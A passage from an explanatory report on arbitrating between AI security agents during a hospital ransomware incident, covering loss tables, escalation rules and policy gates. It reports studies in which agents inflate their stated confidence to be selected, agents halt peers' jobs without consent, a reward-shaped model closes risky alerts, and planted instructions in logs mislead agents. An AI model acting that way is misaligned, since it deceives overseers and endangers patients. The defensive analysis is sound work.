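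The stronger model also reduced the commander's breaches, from 15 to 8 of 60 episodes on the perfect network and from 22 to 4 of 60 with false reports. Over these 120 episodes, the stronger commander had 12 breaches and the low-cost auction team had 21. A hospital choosing between the stronger commander and an auction among low-cost agents could therefore reasonably prefer the commander, provided its network keeps working. The study did not test the stronger commander with lost messages or short radio range.

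Neither design helped when the models misjudged the objects they were shown. In a small test with five starting positions, the models received a picture of each object, and the intruders' pictures showed drones built from stuffed birds. The stronger model left intruders out of its plans in 59 per cent of its answers as a bidder and 61 per cent of its decisions as commander. A one-sentence warning that some intruders might be disguised as birds reduced these rates to 0 and 25 per cent respectively.

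### From the arena to the hospital

The simulation paused while the models answered. A typical answer took 2.0 seconds from the low-cost model and 5.7 from the stronger one, so in real time the stronger model could have made about seven decisions in 40 seconds instead of forty. The delay matters less at the hospital, where the attack takes ten minutes to reach the backups. The defenders also moved in a flat arena, sensed intruders without error, and always knew where their teammates were, even when out of radio range. A hospital agent might not know that another agent had gone offline.

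Duplicate work was also unusually harmful in the arena, because when two defenders chased one intruder, another intruder was free to reach the region. If two hospital agents both disable the same account, they may lose only a few seconds. The auction would help the hospital more with long jobs, such as searching hundreds of computers for the attacker's programs.

### The case for a coordinator

Two studies of ordinary office and software work are more favourable to central coordination. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and team designs, giving teams and single agents equal computing budgets. On financial analysis, where agents could study different documents in parallel, a centrally coordinated team scored 81 per cent higher than a single agent. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step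 depended on the one before, every team scored lower than a single agent, and the centrally coordinated team scored 50 per cent lower.

In the study, independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centrally coordinated agents and 7.8 times for decentralised ones. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, not the number of wrong answers. Measured by failed tasks, teams had only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the error rate of a single agent.

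The decentralised teams also coordinated through rounds of debate, not an auction. They scored higher than the central design on web browsing, office tasks and game planning, and lower on financial analysis and software repair. The results from Kim and colleagues therefore give the hospital a better reason to avoid splitting up dependent steps than to put a commander in charge of everything. Copying the memory and then restoring the server is one example of such steps.

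The evidence for a coordinator is stronger when agents serve different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a coordinator serving everybody with teams in which each person had their own agent. The agents shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for releasing software. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result on the computing budget, compared with 30 per cent for a team that could exchange messages. In the fully booked clinic, the coordinator found an urgent patient a place in time and rebooked the displaced patient in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 71 per cent for the team.

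As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Agents built on some other models stopped or shrank their peers' jobs without consent about four to seven times per episode. In the group orders and bookings, teammates nearly always sent the needed request to the agent placing the order, but when that agent committed, it had the message in front of it only 47 to 67 per cent of the time.

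The remedies suggest that much of the coordinator's advantage came from clear priorities and complete information. On the computing budget, teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator once they had a lead who ranked jobs by value, which fits the earlier finding about safety leads. But in the software queue, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead once they all knew the order of priority. Clinic teams with firmer booking instructions reached 95 per cent, compared with the coordinator's 84.

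For the group orders and bookings, the most useful single change was a program that blocked an agent from committing until it had read its messages. When Opus 5 teams reran episodes that had failed before, 73 per cent of the reruns succeeded with this check, compared with 46 per cent with no change and 47 per cent when only a lead could place the order. A hospital could add a similar check to its policy gate, so that the recovery agent cannot start the restore while a message from the forensic agent is unread.

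### Whose scores count

Paliskara and colleagues did not test an auction. The four perimeter defenders shared the goal of keeping intruders out and scored tasks with the same formula, so a bid of 1.5 meant much the same from any of them. The hospital's agents have no common scale. If the endpoint agent scores jobs by how many computers they protect and the availability agent by how many wards they keep running, one may outbid the other only because it uses bigger numbers.

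The auction also doesn't prevent incompatible jobs from being assigned. Suppose the list contains "isolate the laboratory server" and "keep the laboratory server connected". The endpoint agent wins the first and the availability agent wins the second. Each job has one owner, so the assignment is conflict-free in the sense Choi, Brunet and How proved, but the two agents can still undo each other's work. Somebody has to remove one of those jobs from the list before the bidding starts, which means deciding how much harm each would do.

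## How can an arbiter weigh the cost of acting against the cost of waiting?

To compare responses, an arbiter needs to measure harm to the computers and harm to the wards on the same scale. The hospital can provide that scale with a loss table. Each row is a possible response, each column is something that may be happening on the server, and each cell is the harm the hospital expects from that response in that case. Staff fill in the table before an attack, with approval from someone accountable for the patients, and the arbiter uses it instead of each agent's own estimates of harm.

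Those costs may come from how a vendor trained the agent. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) describes a small model trained to sort security alerts. The model gained 1 point for closing a harmless alert and lost 1 for closing a real attack. It gained half a point for sending a real attack to a person and nothing for sending a harmless alert. If p is the probability of an attack, closing the alert scores 1 − 2p on average and sending it on scores 0.5p, so closing scores higher whenever p is below 0.4. A hospital that bought this model could be letting it close alerts with a 39 per cent chance of being attacks, without having chosen that threshold. Canale treats the link between the reward and the model's behaviour as a hypothesis. Making the penalty for closing an attack five times larger reduced these mistakes on unfamiliar attack types in one training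 run but not in another.

### Three responses to the same alert

Suppose the evidence puts the probability of ransomware on the laboratory server at 0.3. The hospital's table has three responses, with losses in arbitrary points:

| Response | If it is ransomware | If it is harmless | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the server now | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Disable the one account | 300 | 5 | 93.5 |
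| Block file writes briefly, copy the memory, then isolate only if needed | 120 | 10 | 43 |

The loss from isolation is 80 whether or not there was an attack, because the wards lose their test results in both cases. The loss from disabling the account is 5 if the activity is harmless, but 300 if it is ransomware, because the attacker may have another way in. A response's expected loss is the sum of its losses in each case, each multiplied by the probability of that case. With a 0.3 probability of ransomware, the expected loss from disabling the account is 0.3 × 300 + 0.7 × 5, or 93.5.

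The staged response in the last row has the lowest expected loss, although neither the endpoint agent nor the availability agent proposed it. An arbiter that only chose between their two proposals would have isolated the server, at nearly twice the expected loss. The arbiter therefore needs to consider responses beyond those the agents propose.

With more than two possible responses, there is more than one threshold. Below a probability of about 0.03, disabling the account has the lowest expected loss. Between about 0.03 and 0.64, the staged response does. Above about 0.64, immediate isolation does, because the check then mostly delays an isolation that the hospital will need anyway.

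O'Hara (2026) designed a system for industrial networks in which one branch scores the evidence for security and another scores it for continuity of operations. A third component decides between them or refers the dispute to a person. The conflict between the branches closely resembles the hospital's, but O'Hara tested the system on only five scenarios. Because the two scores are separate, the third component must also work out the trade-off between security and continuity, which a shared table would set in advance.

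### A faulty check, and a patient in surgery

The figure of 43 assumes that the check always gives the right answer. Suppose it misses one attack in ten. In an attack, the staged response loses 120, made up of 40 for damage and disruption during the check and 80 for the isolation that follows. If the check misses the attack, the hospital avoids the 80 but suffers the full 300, for a total of 340. The average loss in an attack is then 0.9 × 120 + 0.1 × 340 = 142, which raises the expected loss to 49.6, still far below the 80 for immediate isolation. Immediate isolation becomes the better choice only if the check misses more than about 56 per cent of attacks.

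The answer changes much more if surgeons urgently need the laboratory's results, because isolation might then cost 400 instead of 80. Disabling the account still has an expected loss of 93.5, which is now the lowest of the three. Even if the check confirmed ransomware, the hospital would rather disable the account, at 300, than isolate the server, at 400. The staged response would therefore cost 340 in an attack and 10 otherwise, or 109 on average. Its true cost could be higher, because blocking file writes could also stop new results from reaching the surgeons.

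But suppose the ransomware is also heading for the computers that monitor intensive care patients, so that failing to stop it would mean a loss of 900. Disabling the account now has an expected loss of 273.5. The staged response has a loss of 440 in an attack, because the hospital would isolate the server after confirming the attack, but its expected loss is 139, again the lowest. The table can settle this case where a fixed ranking of hazards could not, but only if somebody is willing to put both dangers to patients on one scale.

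### When more evidence is worth the wait

The same arithmetic shows how much damage and delay the hospital should accept in order to check first. Without a check, its best choice in the original table is isolation, with an expected loss of 80. If it could learn the truth without delay or damage, it would isolate the server in the 30 per cent of cases with ransomware and do nothing in the rest, for an expected loss of 24. Perfect information is therefore worth 56 points. The actual check adds a loss of 40 in an attack and 10 otherwise, which averages 19, so it leaves the hospital 37 points better off.

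Evidence is worth waiting for only if it could change what the hospital does. In the surgery case, before the threat to intensive care, the same check is nearly worthless because the hospital would disable the account whether the check confirmed ransomware or was never run. Even perfect information could save only the 5 points lost by disabling the account needlessly, or 3.5 on average, and getting it would lose 19.

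*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) tests a decision rule that treats gathering evidence as one of the possible actions. Its program decides whether a robot should carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse. The penalty is 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction and 4 for refusing a clear one. Asking carries a penalty of 1 if the instruction was clear and 2 if it was unsafe. If every instruction is either clear or unsafe, the robot acts when it is more than about 95 per cent sure that the instruction is clear, refuses when it is less than 40 per cent sure, and asks in between.

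Derner fitted the program's probabilities on household instructions. On new ones, the program's average loss was 0.28 per instruction, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for the alternatives, which included putting the costs in the model's prompt and letting the model decide. The program carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the tests. In other settings, its loss was significantly lower in only about half the comparisons, though never significantly higher. It also needed eleven model answers per decision, and the tests used small models and written instructions. These results give the hospital a reason to let the agents estimate probabilities and have a simple program do the arithmetic.

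*Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) applies a related idea to incident response. A language model proposes several actions and predicts how long recovery would take after each one. If the predictions differ too much, the system delays acting, tests the leading action in a digital twin or asks an expert, and tries again. A stricter limit on how much the predictions may differ lets fewer useless actions through but requires more tests. The system cut recovery times by up to 30 per cent compared with leading models of 2025.

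However, Hammar and colleagues' basic measure compares only predicted recovery times. If isolating the server and disabling the account were both predicted to lead to recovery in two hours, the measure would show no disagreement, regardless of the effect on the wards. The researchers note that a SOC could add a requirement to keep services available. A test in a digital twin also depends on simulating the right attack, and *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (2026) identifies misjudged attack tactics as the main unsolved problem in its planner.

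An arbiter can also get more evidence by waiting for a person to review an alert. In a simulation by Canale, people who reviewed every alert contained 32 attacks, with a median time of 28.7 minutes. When a model could contain or dismiss alerts by itself, the median fell to 8.9 minutes, but only 17 attacks were contained, partly because the model had dismissed others as harmless. The model also took 16 containment actions a day, 2 of them against legitimate activity. The two medians cover different sets of attacks, so they don't show how much faster the same attack would have ended. Still, if ransomware can reach the hospital's backups in ten minutes, the loss table should include the damage that could occur during a wait of nearly half an hour.

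### Actions that cannot be undone

The table should charge an irreversible action, such as a restore that erases the server's memory, for the later choices it removes.

Suppose waiting ten minutes to copy the memory before the restore would cause 30 points of harm through lost service. There is a 20 per cent chance that the memory holds the only trace of the attacker's second way in, and losing that trace would cause 200 points of harm because the attacker could return. The expected harm from losing evidence by restoring now is therefore 40 points, so waiting is better. If the chance were below 15 per cent, restoring at once would be better for the hospital.

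Adding a fixed penalty to every irreversible action is simpler, but it counts the same harm twice if the table already includes it. It can also bias the arbiter towards waiting, which can be irreversible too. Once ransomware has encrypted the only backup, the hospital can't take back its decision to wait. Reconnecting the server also doesn't undo the harm to a patient whose results came too late.

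### When nobody trusts the probability

Sometimes the hospital has no credible probability to use, perhaps because the attack is new or the attacker may have planted much of the evidence. Two older rules from decision theory don't require one. Under the worst-case rule, the arbiter chooses the response whose largest possible loss is smallest. Under the regret rule, the arbiter calculates how far each response would fall short of the best one in each possible situation, then chooses the response whose largest shortfall is smallest.

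| Response | Worst loss | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the server now | 80 | 75 |
| Disable the one account | 300 | 220 |
| Staged response | 120 | 40 |

Using the original table, an arbiter that follows the worst-case rule isolates the server, while one that follows the regret rule chooses the staged response, which is never more than 40 points worse than the best choice.

The worst-case rule works poorly for everyday alerts. It would isolate the server even if ransomware were the cause only once in a thousand alerts, so the wards would constantly lose their results. It makes more sense for a loss the hospital could not survive, such as the loss of every backup.

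The regret rule has an odder defect: its choice can depend on a response nobody would use. Suppose a vendor offers a clean-up tool that would limit the loss to 20 if there is ransomware but would wreck a healthy server, for a loss of 500. Nobody would run it on a 30 per cent suspicion. Yet adding it to the table raises the staged response's greatest regret to 100, because the tool's loss in an attack is 100 points lower. Isolation's greatest regret stays at 75, so the rule now selects isolation.

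The hospital often can't give an exact probability but can narrow it to a range. If its staff can agree only that the probability lies between 0.1 and 0.5, the staged response's expected loss lies between 21 and 65. At every probability in that range, the staged response has a lower expected loss than either alternative, so the staff don't need to agree on an exact number.

### An established score for countermeasures

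Researchers on automated intrusion response have tried to compare countermeasures in this way for years. One well-documented method is the return-on-response-investment index (RORI), which Gonzalez-Granadillo, Ponchel and colleagues (2014), in *Combining Technical and Financial Impacts for Countermeasure Selection*, calculate as

RORI = (ALE × RM − ARC)/(ARC + AIV) × 100.

ALE is the yearly loss the organisation expects from the attack if it does nothing, and RM is the share of that loss the countermeasure prevents. ARC is the countermeasure's yearly cost, including the harm it does to legitimate users. AIV is the yearly value of the infrastructure, which is the same for every option. The arbiter chooses the option with the highest score.

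In their example, anti-malware software protects 900 of a company's 2,700 user computers, and malware turns up on an unprotected one. The company expects to lose €100,000 a year to such malware, and its infrastructure is worth €75,000 a year. The last column below is ALE × RM − ARC, the numerator of the formula.

| Response | Yearly cost | Risk removed | RORI | Saving after cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
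| Do nothing | €0 | 0% | 0% | €0 |
| Protect only the infected computer | €17 | 1% | 1.31% | €983 |
| Protect 1,100 more computers | €18,700 | 39% | 21.66% | €20,300 |
| Protect all 1,800 remaining computers | €40,600 | 65% | 21.11% | €24,400 |

The third option has the highest RORI, although the fourth would save the company €4,100 more each year. An organisation choosing one response to one incident normally wants the smallest total loss, though a ratio can be useful for spreading a limited budget over many projects. The ranking also depends on the value of the infrastructure, which is irrelevant to the choice. If the infrastructure were worth more than about €90,000 a year, the fourth option would rank first, even with the same malware and responses.

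RORI is more useful for handling incompatible countermeasures. *Using a 3D Geometrical Model to Improve Accuracy* (Gonzalez Granadillo, Garcia-Alfaro and Debar, 2015) records which measures exclude each other, groups the compatible ones, and scores each group as a single option. It adds up the costs within a group but counts overlapping protection only once. In a case based on an Olympic Games' computer systems, the best single measure against two simultaneous web attacks removed 72 per cent of the risk. Adding a compatible measure raised this to 85 per cent for another €400 a year.

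The hospital's arbiter could use the same step to rule out any plan that both isolates the server and relies on it to serve the wards. But the method scores groups of actions without regard to their order, so the hospital would have to list each order of copying the memory and restoring the server as a separate plan. It would also need loss figures per incident instead of per year.

FAIR Institute's *Measuring the Return on Cyber Risk Reduction* criticises the older return-on-security-investment ratio, from which RORI is derived, for repeating mistakes that other professions have already corrected. Gonzalez-Granadillo and colleagues, who developed RORI, warn that using subjective values for how well a protection works would defeat the attempt to make the result rational, yet experts supply many of the other inputs.

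### Which decisions survive bad guesses

The main objection to weighing costs this way is that the numbers are guesses. The loss scale used by Gonzalez-Granadillo and colleagues values a "minor" loss of assets at $1,000 and a "serious" one at $1,000,000, so a disagreement over one word can change a cost a thousandfold. *Survivor* (2019), a system for responding to intrusions on a single computer, uses labels such as "low" and "high" instead of dollar amounts, on the assumption that organisations lack accurate asset values and records of past intrusions. Labels are easier to agree on, but they can't show whether a low chance of a high loss is worse than a high chance of a low one, which is often what the agents disagree about.

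A better reply is to test how wrong each guess would have to be to change the decision. The hospital doesn't need to express its losses in money, since multiplying every loss by ten leaves the ranking as it was. For the staged response, changing one number at a time gives these limits:

| Guess | Value used | Staged response still wins if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of ransomware | 0.3 | between 0.03 and 0.64 |
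| Cost of isolating the server | 80 | between 27 and 248 |
| Loss if disabling the account fails to stop ransomware | 300 | above 132 |
| Loss during the check in an attack | 40 | below 163 |
| Attacks the check misses | none | below 56% |

Most of these guesses could be wrong by a factor of two without changing the answer. But if the server could not block file writes, the hospital would have to choose between isolating it, at 80, and disabling the account, at 93.5. That choice would reverse if the probability were 0.25 instead of 0.3, or if the 300 were 250. No one can estimate such numbers that precisely at 02:00, so the arbiter should treat the two responses as tied.

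Several moderate errors can also combine to change which response is best, even if none would do so alone. Suppose the probability is 0.5, the loss during the check is 80, and the check misses one attack in five. Each value is within its limit, but together they raise the staged response's expected loss to 107, which is higher than that of immediate isolation. The hospital should therefore vary the guesses together, for example by having a program draw thousands of combinations from plausible ranges and count how often each response has the lowest expected loss.

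### Agents that exaggerate to win

The arbiter takes the losses from the table rather than from the agents, but it may still rely on the agents for the probability. An agent could trigger isolation by reporting 0.7 instead of 0.3, since the threshold is 0.64.

An agent can exaggerate without bad intent. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), agents' stated confidence was consistently higher than their success rate, though it still helped to rank their answers. The hospital can correct for this using past cases. If only 60 per cent of the alerts that an agent rated 0.9 were real attacks, the arbiter should treat its 0.9 as 0.6. The correction fails if the agent gives every case the same number, as Canale's small trained models did with a stated confidence of 0.9.

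Correcting past reports also fails if agents report differently once something depends on their reports. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six agents report how confident they were in the results they had found in a web search. When the instructions rewarded agents for being among the two selected, their average confidence rose by 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the agents that could get themselves selected by exaggerating, 95.8 per cent did so.

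One remedy is to score each report against what happened. The Brier score, a common method, gives an agent 1 − (r − y)², where r is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. An agent that reports 0.9 scores 0.99 if the attack is real and 0.19 if it isn't. An agent maximizes its expected score by reporting the probability it believes, and a report that differs from that belief by d lowers its expected score by d².

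That penalty is tiny for small exaggerations. Suppose an agent believes the probability is 0.60 but needs to report 0.70 to have its proposal chosen. Exaggerating increases its penalty by 0.01 on average, so the agent gains whenever being chosen is worth more than that to it. In the experiment, adding the score reduced the average exaggeration to 0.070, but 51.6 per cent of the agents still crossed the cutoff.

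Subtracting the value of being selected from an agent's reward worked much better, because winning then brought no advantage. Zhou and colleagues tested this with agents that could look up the expected reward for each possible report. Under ordinary scoring, 75.3 per cent crossed the cutoff, but only 2.1 per cent did with the subtraction. The subtraction has to be accurate. In a simulation where the value of selection was wrong by 5 per cent, the right agents were selected only about 15 per cent of the time, though a more elaborate version raised this to 46.5 per cent.

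*Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (Luo, Pennock and Wang, 2026) describes a method in which agents stake something on their predictions. An agent that wagers *w* and expects to score *a* points better than the others receives *w*(*a* − *cw*) on average, where *c* is a fixed charge. Its best wager is *a*/(2*c*), so an agent that expects no advantage should wager nothing. The system then combines the predictions, weighting each by its agent's wager. Predicting honestly is an agent's best strategy whatever the others do. On question-answering and forecasting tests, the method was about as accurate as centralized ones.

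These schemes influence only agents that respond to rewards. The hospital's agents may have no incentive to win, unless a vendor trained them to get their proposals adopted. A compromised agent won't respond to its score, and one with a good record could do more damage because the arbiter trusts it.

Scoring agents also requires known outcomes, which a SOC often lacks for the alerts it dismisses. Zhou and colleagues deal with a similar gap by checking a random sample of all reports, including those of agents that were not selected. Checking only one in ten gave the rewards 15 to 30 times the variance of checking them all. Once the hospital has isolated the server, it can't find out whether the ransomware would have spread to ten more, so it should score agents on questions it can still answer afterwards, such as whether the server had ransomware.

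## Which disagreements should go to a person, and who is answerable?

Even a careful loss table can leave two responses almost tied, and it can't cover a danger nobody thought to enter. The simplest remedy is to escalate every conflict between agents to a person.

A person may know something that no agent can look up, for example that the surgeon has just finished operating. A person can also answer for the choice afterwards, to a patient's family or in court, which software cannot do. In US guidance, Nelson and colleagues write that an organisation's leaders may have the authority to decide on high-impact actions, such as shutting down a critical service, and that the owners of the affected systems may have valuable advice about priorities. They also recommend that decisions during an incident consider safety and operational risks as well as cybersecurity.

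### How long a person has

The main argument against always asking a person is that some attacks move faster than people can answer. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) measures breakout time, the time between an intruder's first access and their move to a second system. For criminal intrusions in 2025, the average was 29 minutes and the fastest was 27 seconds. CrowdStrike reports a 65 per cent increase in speed since 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes in 2024.

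The hospital's operator takes fifteen minutes to respond, which would be faster than the average intruder if the alert came as soon as the intruder got in. But the intruder's time is measured from entry, so any delay in detection leaves the operator less time. The average also doesn't show how many intruders needed less than fifteen minutes.

Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that one criminal group often breaks in and hands the access to a second group, which carries out the ransomware attack. The median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, partly because the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the break-in. This is not the time until the files are encrypted, but it does mean that a SOC can no longer assume a minor alert leaves it hours to decide.

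Other intruders are slow. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reports that the median time intruders spent undetected rose from 11 to 14 days, largely because of long-term espionage and North Korean IT workers. A hospital that discovers a spy after two weeks usually has time to wake somebody up before acting. Speed is therefore a reason to act without a person in only some attacks.

Operators can also be overloaded. Suppose one operator needs an average of three minutes to decide a conflict. In the simplest queueing model, where arrivals and decision times both vary at random, the average wait before the operator opens a conflict is three minutes if ten arrive per hour, nine minutes if fifteen arrive, and 27 minutes if eighteen arrive. Real attacks produce conflicts in bursts, which makes the wait longer when time is short, and an attacker could provoke trivial conflicts to fill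 the queue.

A person's approval also doesn't guarantee a good decision. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports the objection that people often treat human oversight as a cure-all, even though reviewers can judge AI decisions badly, partly because it is not always clear how a model reached its result. The phishing experiment with Microsoft's analysts gives that objection some support.

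### A gate that allows, blocks or escalates

A policy gate can spare the operator the clear cases. Addington, in *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* (2026), describes a gate called Agent-Lock, which stands between an agent and the tools it uses to act. It works in this order:

1. Before the agent reads a log, Agent-Lock removes or disables text that resembles an instruction in any field an outsider could have written. It also labels each field with its source.
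2. The agent fills in a fixed form with the type of action, the target, the evidence and a way to undo the action. Agent-Lock rejects anything that doesn't fit the form.
3. An ordinary program, not a language model, compares the form with the SOC's records. These include a list of critical machines, the approved maintenance periods, and a score for how reliable each source of evidence has been.
4. The program considers the action together with recent ones. It limits how many disruptive actions an agent can take against a machine or account in a given period, and it escalates after more than three medium-risk actions in under a minute. It also blocks any sequence that would cut the SOC off from its monitoring or login systems.
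5. The program allows the action, blocks it or escalates it.

The checks took an average of 54 milliseconds, compared with two to five seconds for the model's own answer. Addington tested them with GPT-4, an old model, on 50 synthetic cases:

| | Agent alone | Form only | Agent-Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct action carried out (20 real threats) | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Wrong or destructive action (15 harmless events) | 14% | 10% | 0% |
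| Wrong or destructive action (10 planted instructions, 5 false clues against the organisation's own machines) | 22% | 18% | 0% |

Agent-Lock refused 6 per cent of the valid actions, which seems low, but the test is small. Even if the gate let through nearly one in five such errors, it would have about a 5 per cent chance of letting none through in 15 different cases. Addington ran each case five times, but repeating a case gives little evidence of how the gate would handle a new one.

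The test also covered only the checks on individual actions, so there is no evidence yet that the limits and sequence checks in step 4 work. When Addington turned off the check on the source of the evidence, 8 of the 10 planted instructions succeeded. That is hard to reconcile with a 22 per cent violation rate for an agent with no gate. Perhaps the two tests counted success differently.

### The cost of a rule that always blocks

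Agent-Lock's firmest rule is that no agent may isolate or shut down a machine on the most critical list. Addington proves that the rule holds whatever an attacker writes in a log record, if the list is correct, the tools do only what they should, and the attacker can change only one record per decision and cannot change the gate or the list. The rule doesn't depend on the evidence, which keeps the proof short but also means the gate would stop the endpoint agent from isolating a critical server that really has ransomware.

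The published procedure also pages a person only when the verdict is "escalate". A block only sends the agent an error message and adds an entry to the log. If the hospital put its laboratory server on the critical list, a correct proposal to isolate it could be blocked without anyone being paged while the ransomware spread.

Agent-Lock treats any machine missing from the records as critical. This protects a server that someone forgot to register, but also a laptop that an attacker has just connected. The reliability scores can cause a similar problem. Each bad outcome lowers a source's score, and a source that falls below a threshold can no longer justify disruptive actions. Scores change only after the gate allows an action, so a good sensor that falls below the threshold can recover only through minor actions.

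The hospital could keep most of the benefit by having the gate ask a person to decide whenever an agent tries to contain a critical machine, instead of blocking the action. Outright blocks make more sense for actions that are almost never right during an attack, such as deleting the last backup.

### A signed record of each decision

Addington's second design, the Cyber Agent Coordination Protocol (*From Playbooks to Decisions*, 2026), divides the work among three agents and limits what each may do. The Hunter finds evidence and proposes an action but cannot carry it out. The Policy agent checks the proposal against written rules. Its language model may suggest how to interpret a rule, but only a fixed program can grant approval. The Responder acts only when it has a signed approval for that particular proposal. The protocol also has a separate message for recording a reversal.

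Each completed cycle produces a "Decision Card", which links the evidence, the rule, the approval and the resulting change. Each card contains a digital fingerprint of an earlier record, which makes later alterations or deletions detectable.

In a test with 50 simulated scenarios, two analysts took an average of 8.6 seconds to find the evidence and rule that had justified an action using ordinary chat-style logs, and 4.9 seconds using Decision Cards. Addington also reports an improvement over unsigned logs with the same fields but does not give its size, so much of the gain may come from a tidy layout. The time saved matters little in a ten-minute attack, though it could add up in an inquiry into thousands of actions.

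The protocol also prevented all out-of-policy actions in 100 attempts to mislead the Hunter with planted instructions. Addington didn't test what happens when an attacker controls the Policy agent, whose approval everything else depends on. At the hospital, the separation would work only if the firewall and the account system rejected every unsigned command. Otherwise a vendor's agent could still act through the vendor's own console.

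One author created both designs and tested them on invented incidents. More importantly for the hospital, both designs, like Orange's sample policy, check whether a proposal is permitted, not which of two permitted proposals is better. Agent-Lock's sequence checks come closest to comparing proposals because they take into account what earlier actions have done. But if the rules permit both isolating the laboratory server and keeping it running with one account disabled, the result could depend on which request arrives first. The hospital would need to use the gate twice, first to discard forbidden proposals and then to check the combined plan after the arbiter has chosen among the rest.

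### An escalation rule for the hospital

To decide whether to call a person, the arbiter needs to know how much harm the dispute could lead to, whether the hospital could undo that harm, how much time is left, and how deep the disagreement is. A disagreement is shallow if one response has the lowest expected loss under nearly all plausible entries in the loss table, and deep if modest changes to those entries would change the choice.

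The hospital could then use these rules:

1. If neither the proposals nor a delay could cause serious harm, the arbiter decides and records its choice.
2. If an action would permanently destroy something valuable, the arbiter holds it until a person approves, unless waiting threatens a worse permanent loss.
3. If the possible harm is serious but the disagreement is shallow, the arbiter acts and informs the operator.
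4. If the possible harm is serious and the disagreement is deep, the arbiter calls a person. If nobody can answer in time, it carries out the hospital's safe default for that case.

Applied to the disputes over the laboratory server, the rules give these results:

| Dispute | Possible harm | Time left | Disagreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent disables the account | Slight; reversible | Minutes | None about the action | Arbiter picks one agent |
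| Isolate or check first, on a quiet night | Serious; partly reversible | Ten minutes | Shallow | Arbiter starts the check and informs the operator |
| Restore before copying the memory | Lost evidence; permanent | Hours | Deep | Arbiter holds the restore and calls the operator |
| Isolate during surgery, with intensive care also at risk | Deaths; permanent | Ten minutes | Deep | Arbiter buys time and calls a person |

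The last dispute is the hardest, because the operator would answer too late to protect the backups. At 02:04 the arbiter should therefore disable the suspicious account and close the route to the backups. No agent objects to either action, and the hospital can reverse both. These actions remove the earliest deadline but leave open whether to isolate the server. If the next deadline is 02:34, when the ransomware could reach the intensive care monitors, the operator, who can respond by 02:19, has time to decide.

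The arbiter should also call the senior doctor on duty, who is already awake and may be able to find out within two minutes whether the surgeons can manage without the laboratory. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to document who holds authority during an incident, and note that most incident-response policies specify which roles may disconnect or shut down systems. The hospital's policy could give the doctor the final decision when either choice puts patients at risk, with the operator advising on the attack. It should name a deputy in case the doctor doesn't answer within five minutes. It must also state whose decision stands if the doctor and the operator disagree.

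Both of them should see where the agents disagree and the original evidence, as in the display described earlier. They should also see what the arbiter has already done and what will happen if they don't reply. The message might read: "Account disabled and backup route closed at 02:04. Isolate the laboratory server? This stops results to surgery. If nobody decides by 02:29, only results to surgery will pass." The deadline is five minutes before 02:34, which allows one minute to make the change, one to check that it worked, and three to spare.

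The default in that message blocks all the server's traffic except the surgeons' results. That would cut off the other wards, so the arbiter waits as long as it safely can before using it. The default also leaves a narrow path that the ransomware might exploit, but it does less immediate harm than full isolation, and the hospital can reverse it in a minute. Doing nothing would be a poor default here, though it is usually the right one when the proposed action is a restore that would erase evidence.

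An attacker who learns the defaults could try to trigger them with false alarms or by overwhelming the people on call until the deadline passes, so the hospital should choose defaults it could tolerate being triggered needlessly now and then. Once a default takes effect, the arbiter should keep calling and reconsider the decision every few minutes, because the surgery may end. Nobody has shown that these rules work, so the hospital should rehearse them, including the case where nobody answers the phone.

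### Who answers when the agents come from different vendors

Suppose the endpoint agent and the availability agent come from different vendors, and the patient in surgery is harmed after the arbiter isolates the server. Each vendor may be able to show that its own agent worked as described. The harm came from the combination of agents, which the hospital had put together.

The framework that Nelson and colleagues follow makes an organisation's leaders responsible and accountable for cybersecurity risk. An organisation can transfer some responsibilities to an outside provider, but the contract should clearly define them and the provider's authority to act on the organisation's behalf. It should also cover restrictions, such as whether the provider may immediately deactivate a service to contain an incident. This advice concerns outside companies, but an agent that a vendor supplies and keeps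 updating raises the same questions.

Each party should answer for what it controls. If the arbiter approves isolating one machine and the agent isolates another, the agent's vendor should answer for it. If the gate allows something that the hospital's rules forbid, the gate's supplier should. The hospital's leaders should answer for the rules themselves, the loss table, the safe defaults and the number of people on call. It would be unfair to blame an operator who had three minutes to judge a dispute that the hospital could have settled months earlier. The contracts should require each vendor to obey the arbiter's holds and to give notice before changing its agent's model. How a court would divide compensation depends on those contracts and national law.

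Addington argues that Agent-Lock's log gives an organisation a "liability shield", because it can show that an action complied with the policy in force at the time. The question then becomes whether the policy was correct, not why the AI failed. A hospital that wrote the policy gets less protection than the term suggests, because the log may prove both that the isolation followed the rules and that the rules didn't account for surgery. The log would still help to establish what happened, provided that the hospital keeps one record covering all the agents and doesn't depend on each vendor's own account.

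### Whether the EU's oversight duty applies

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, as published by activeMind.legal, overseers must be able to override or reverse the system's output, stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, and stop the system so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state". A stop button that interrupts a restore halfway might not meet that standard.

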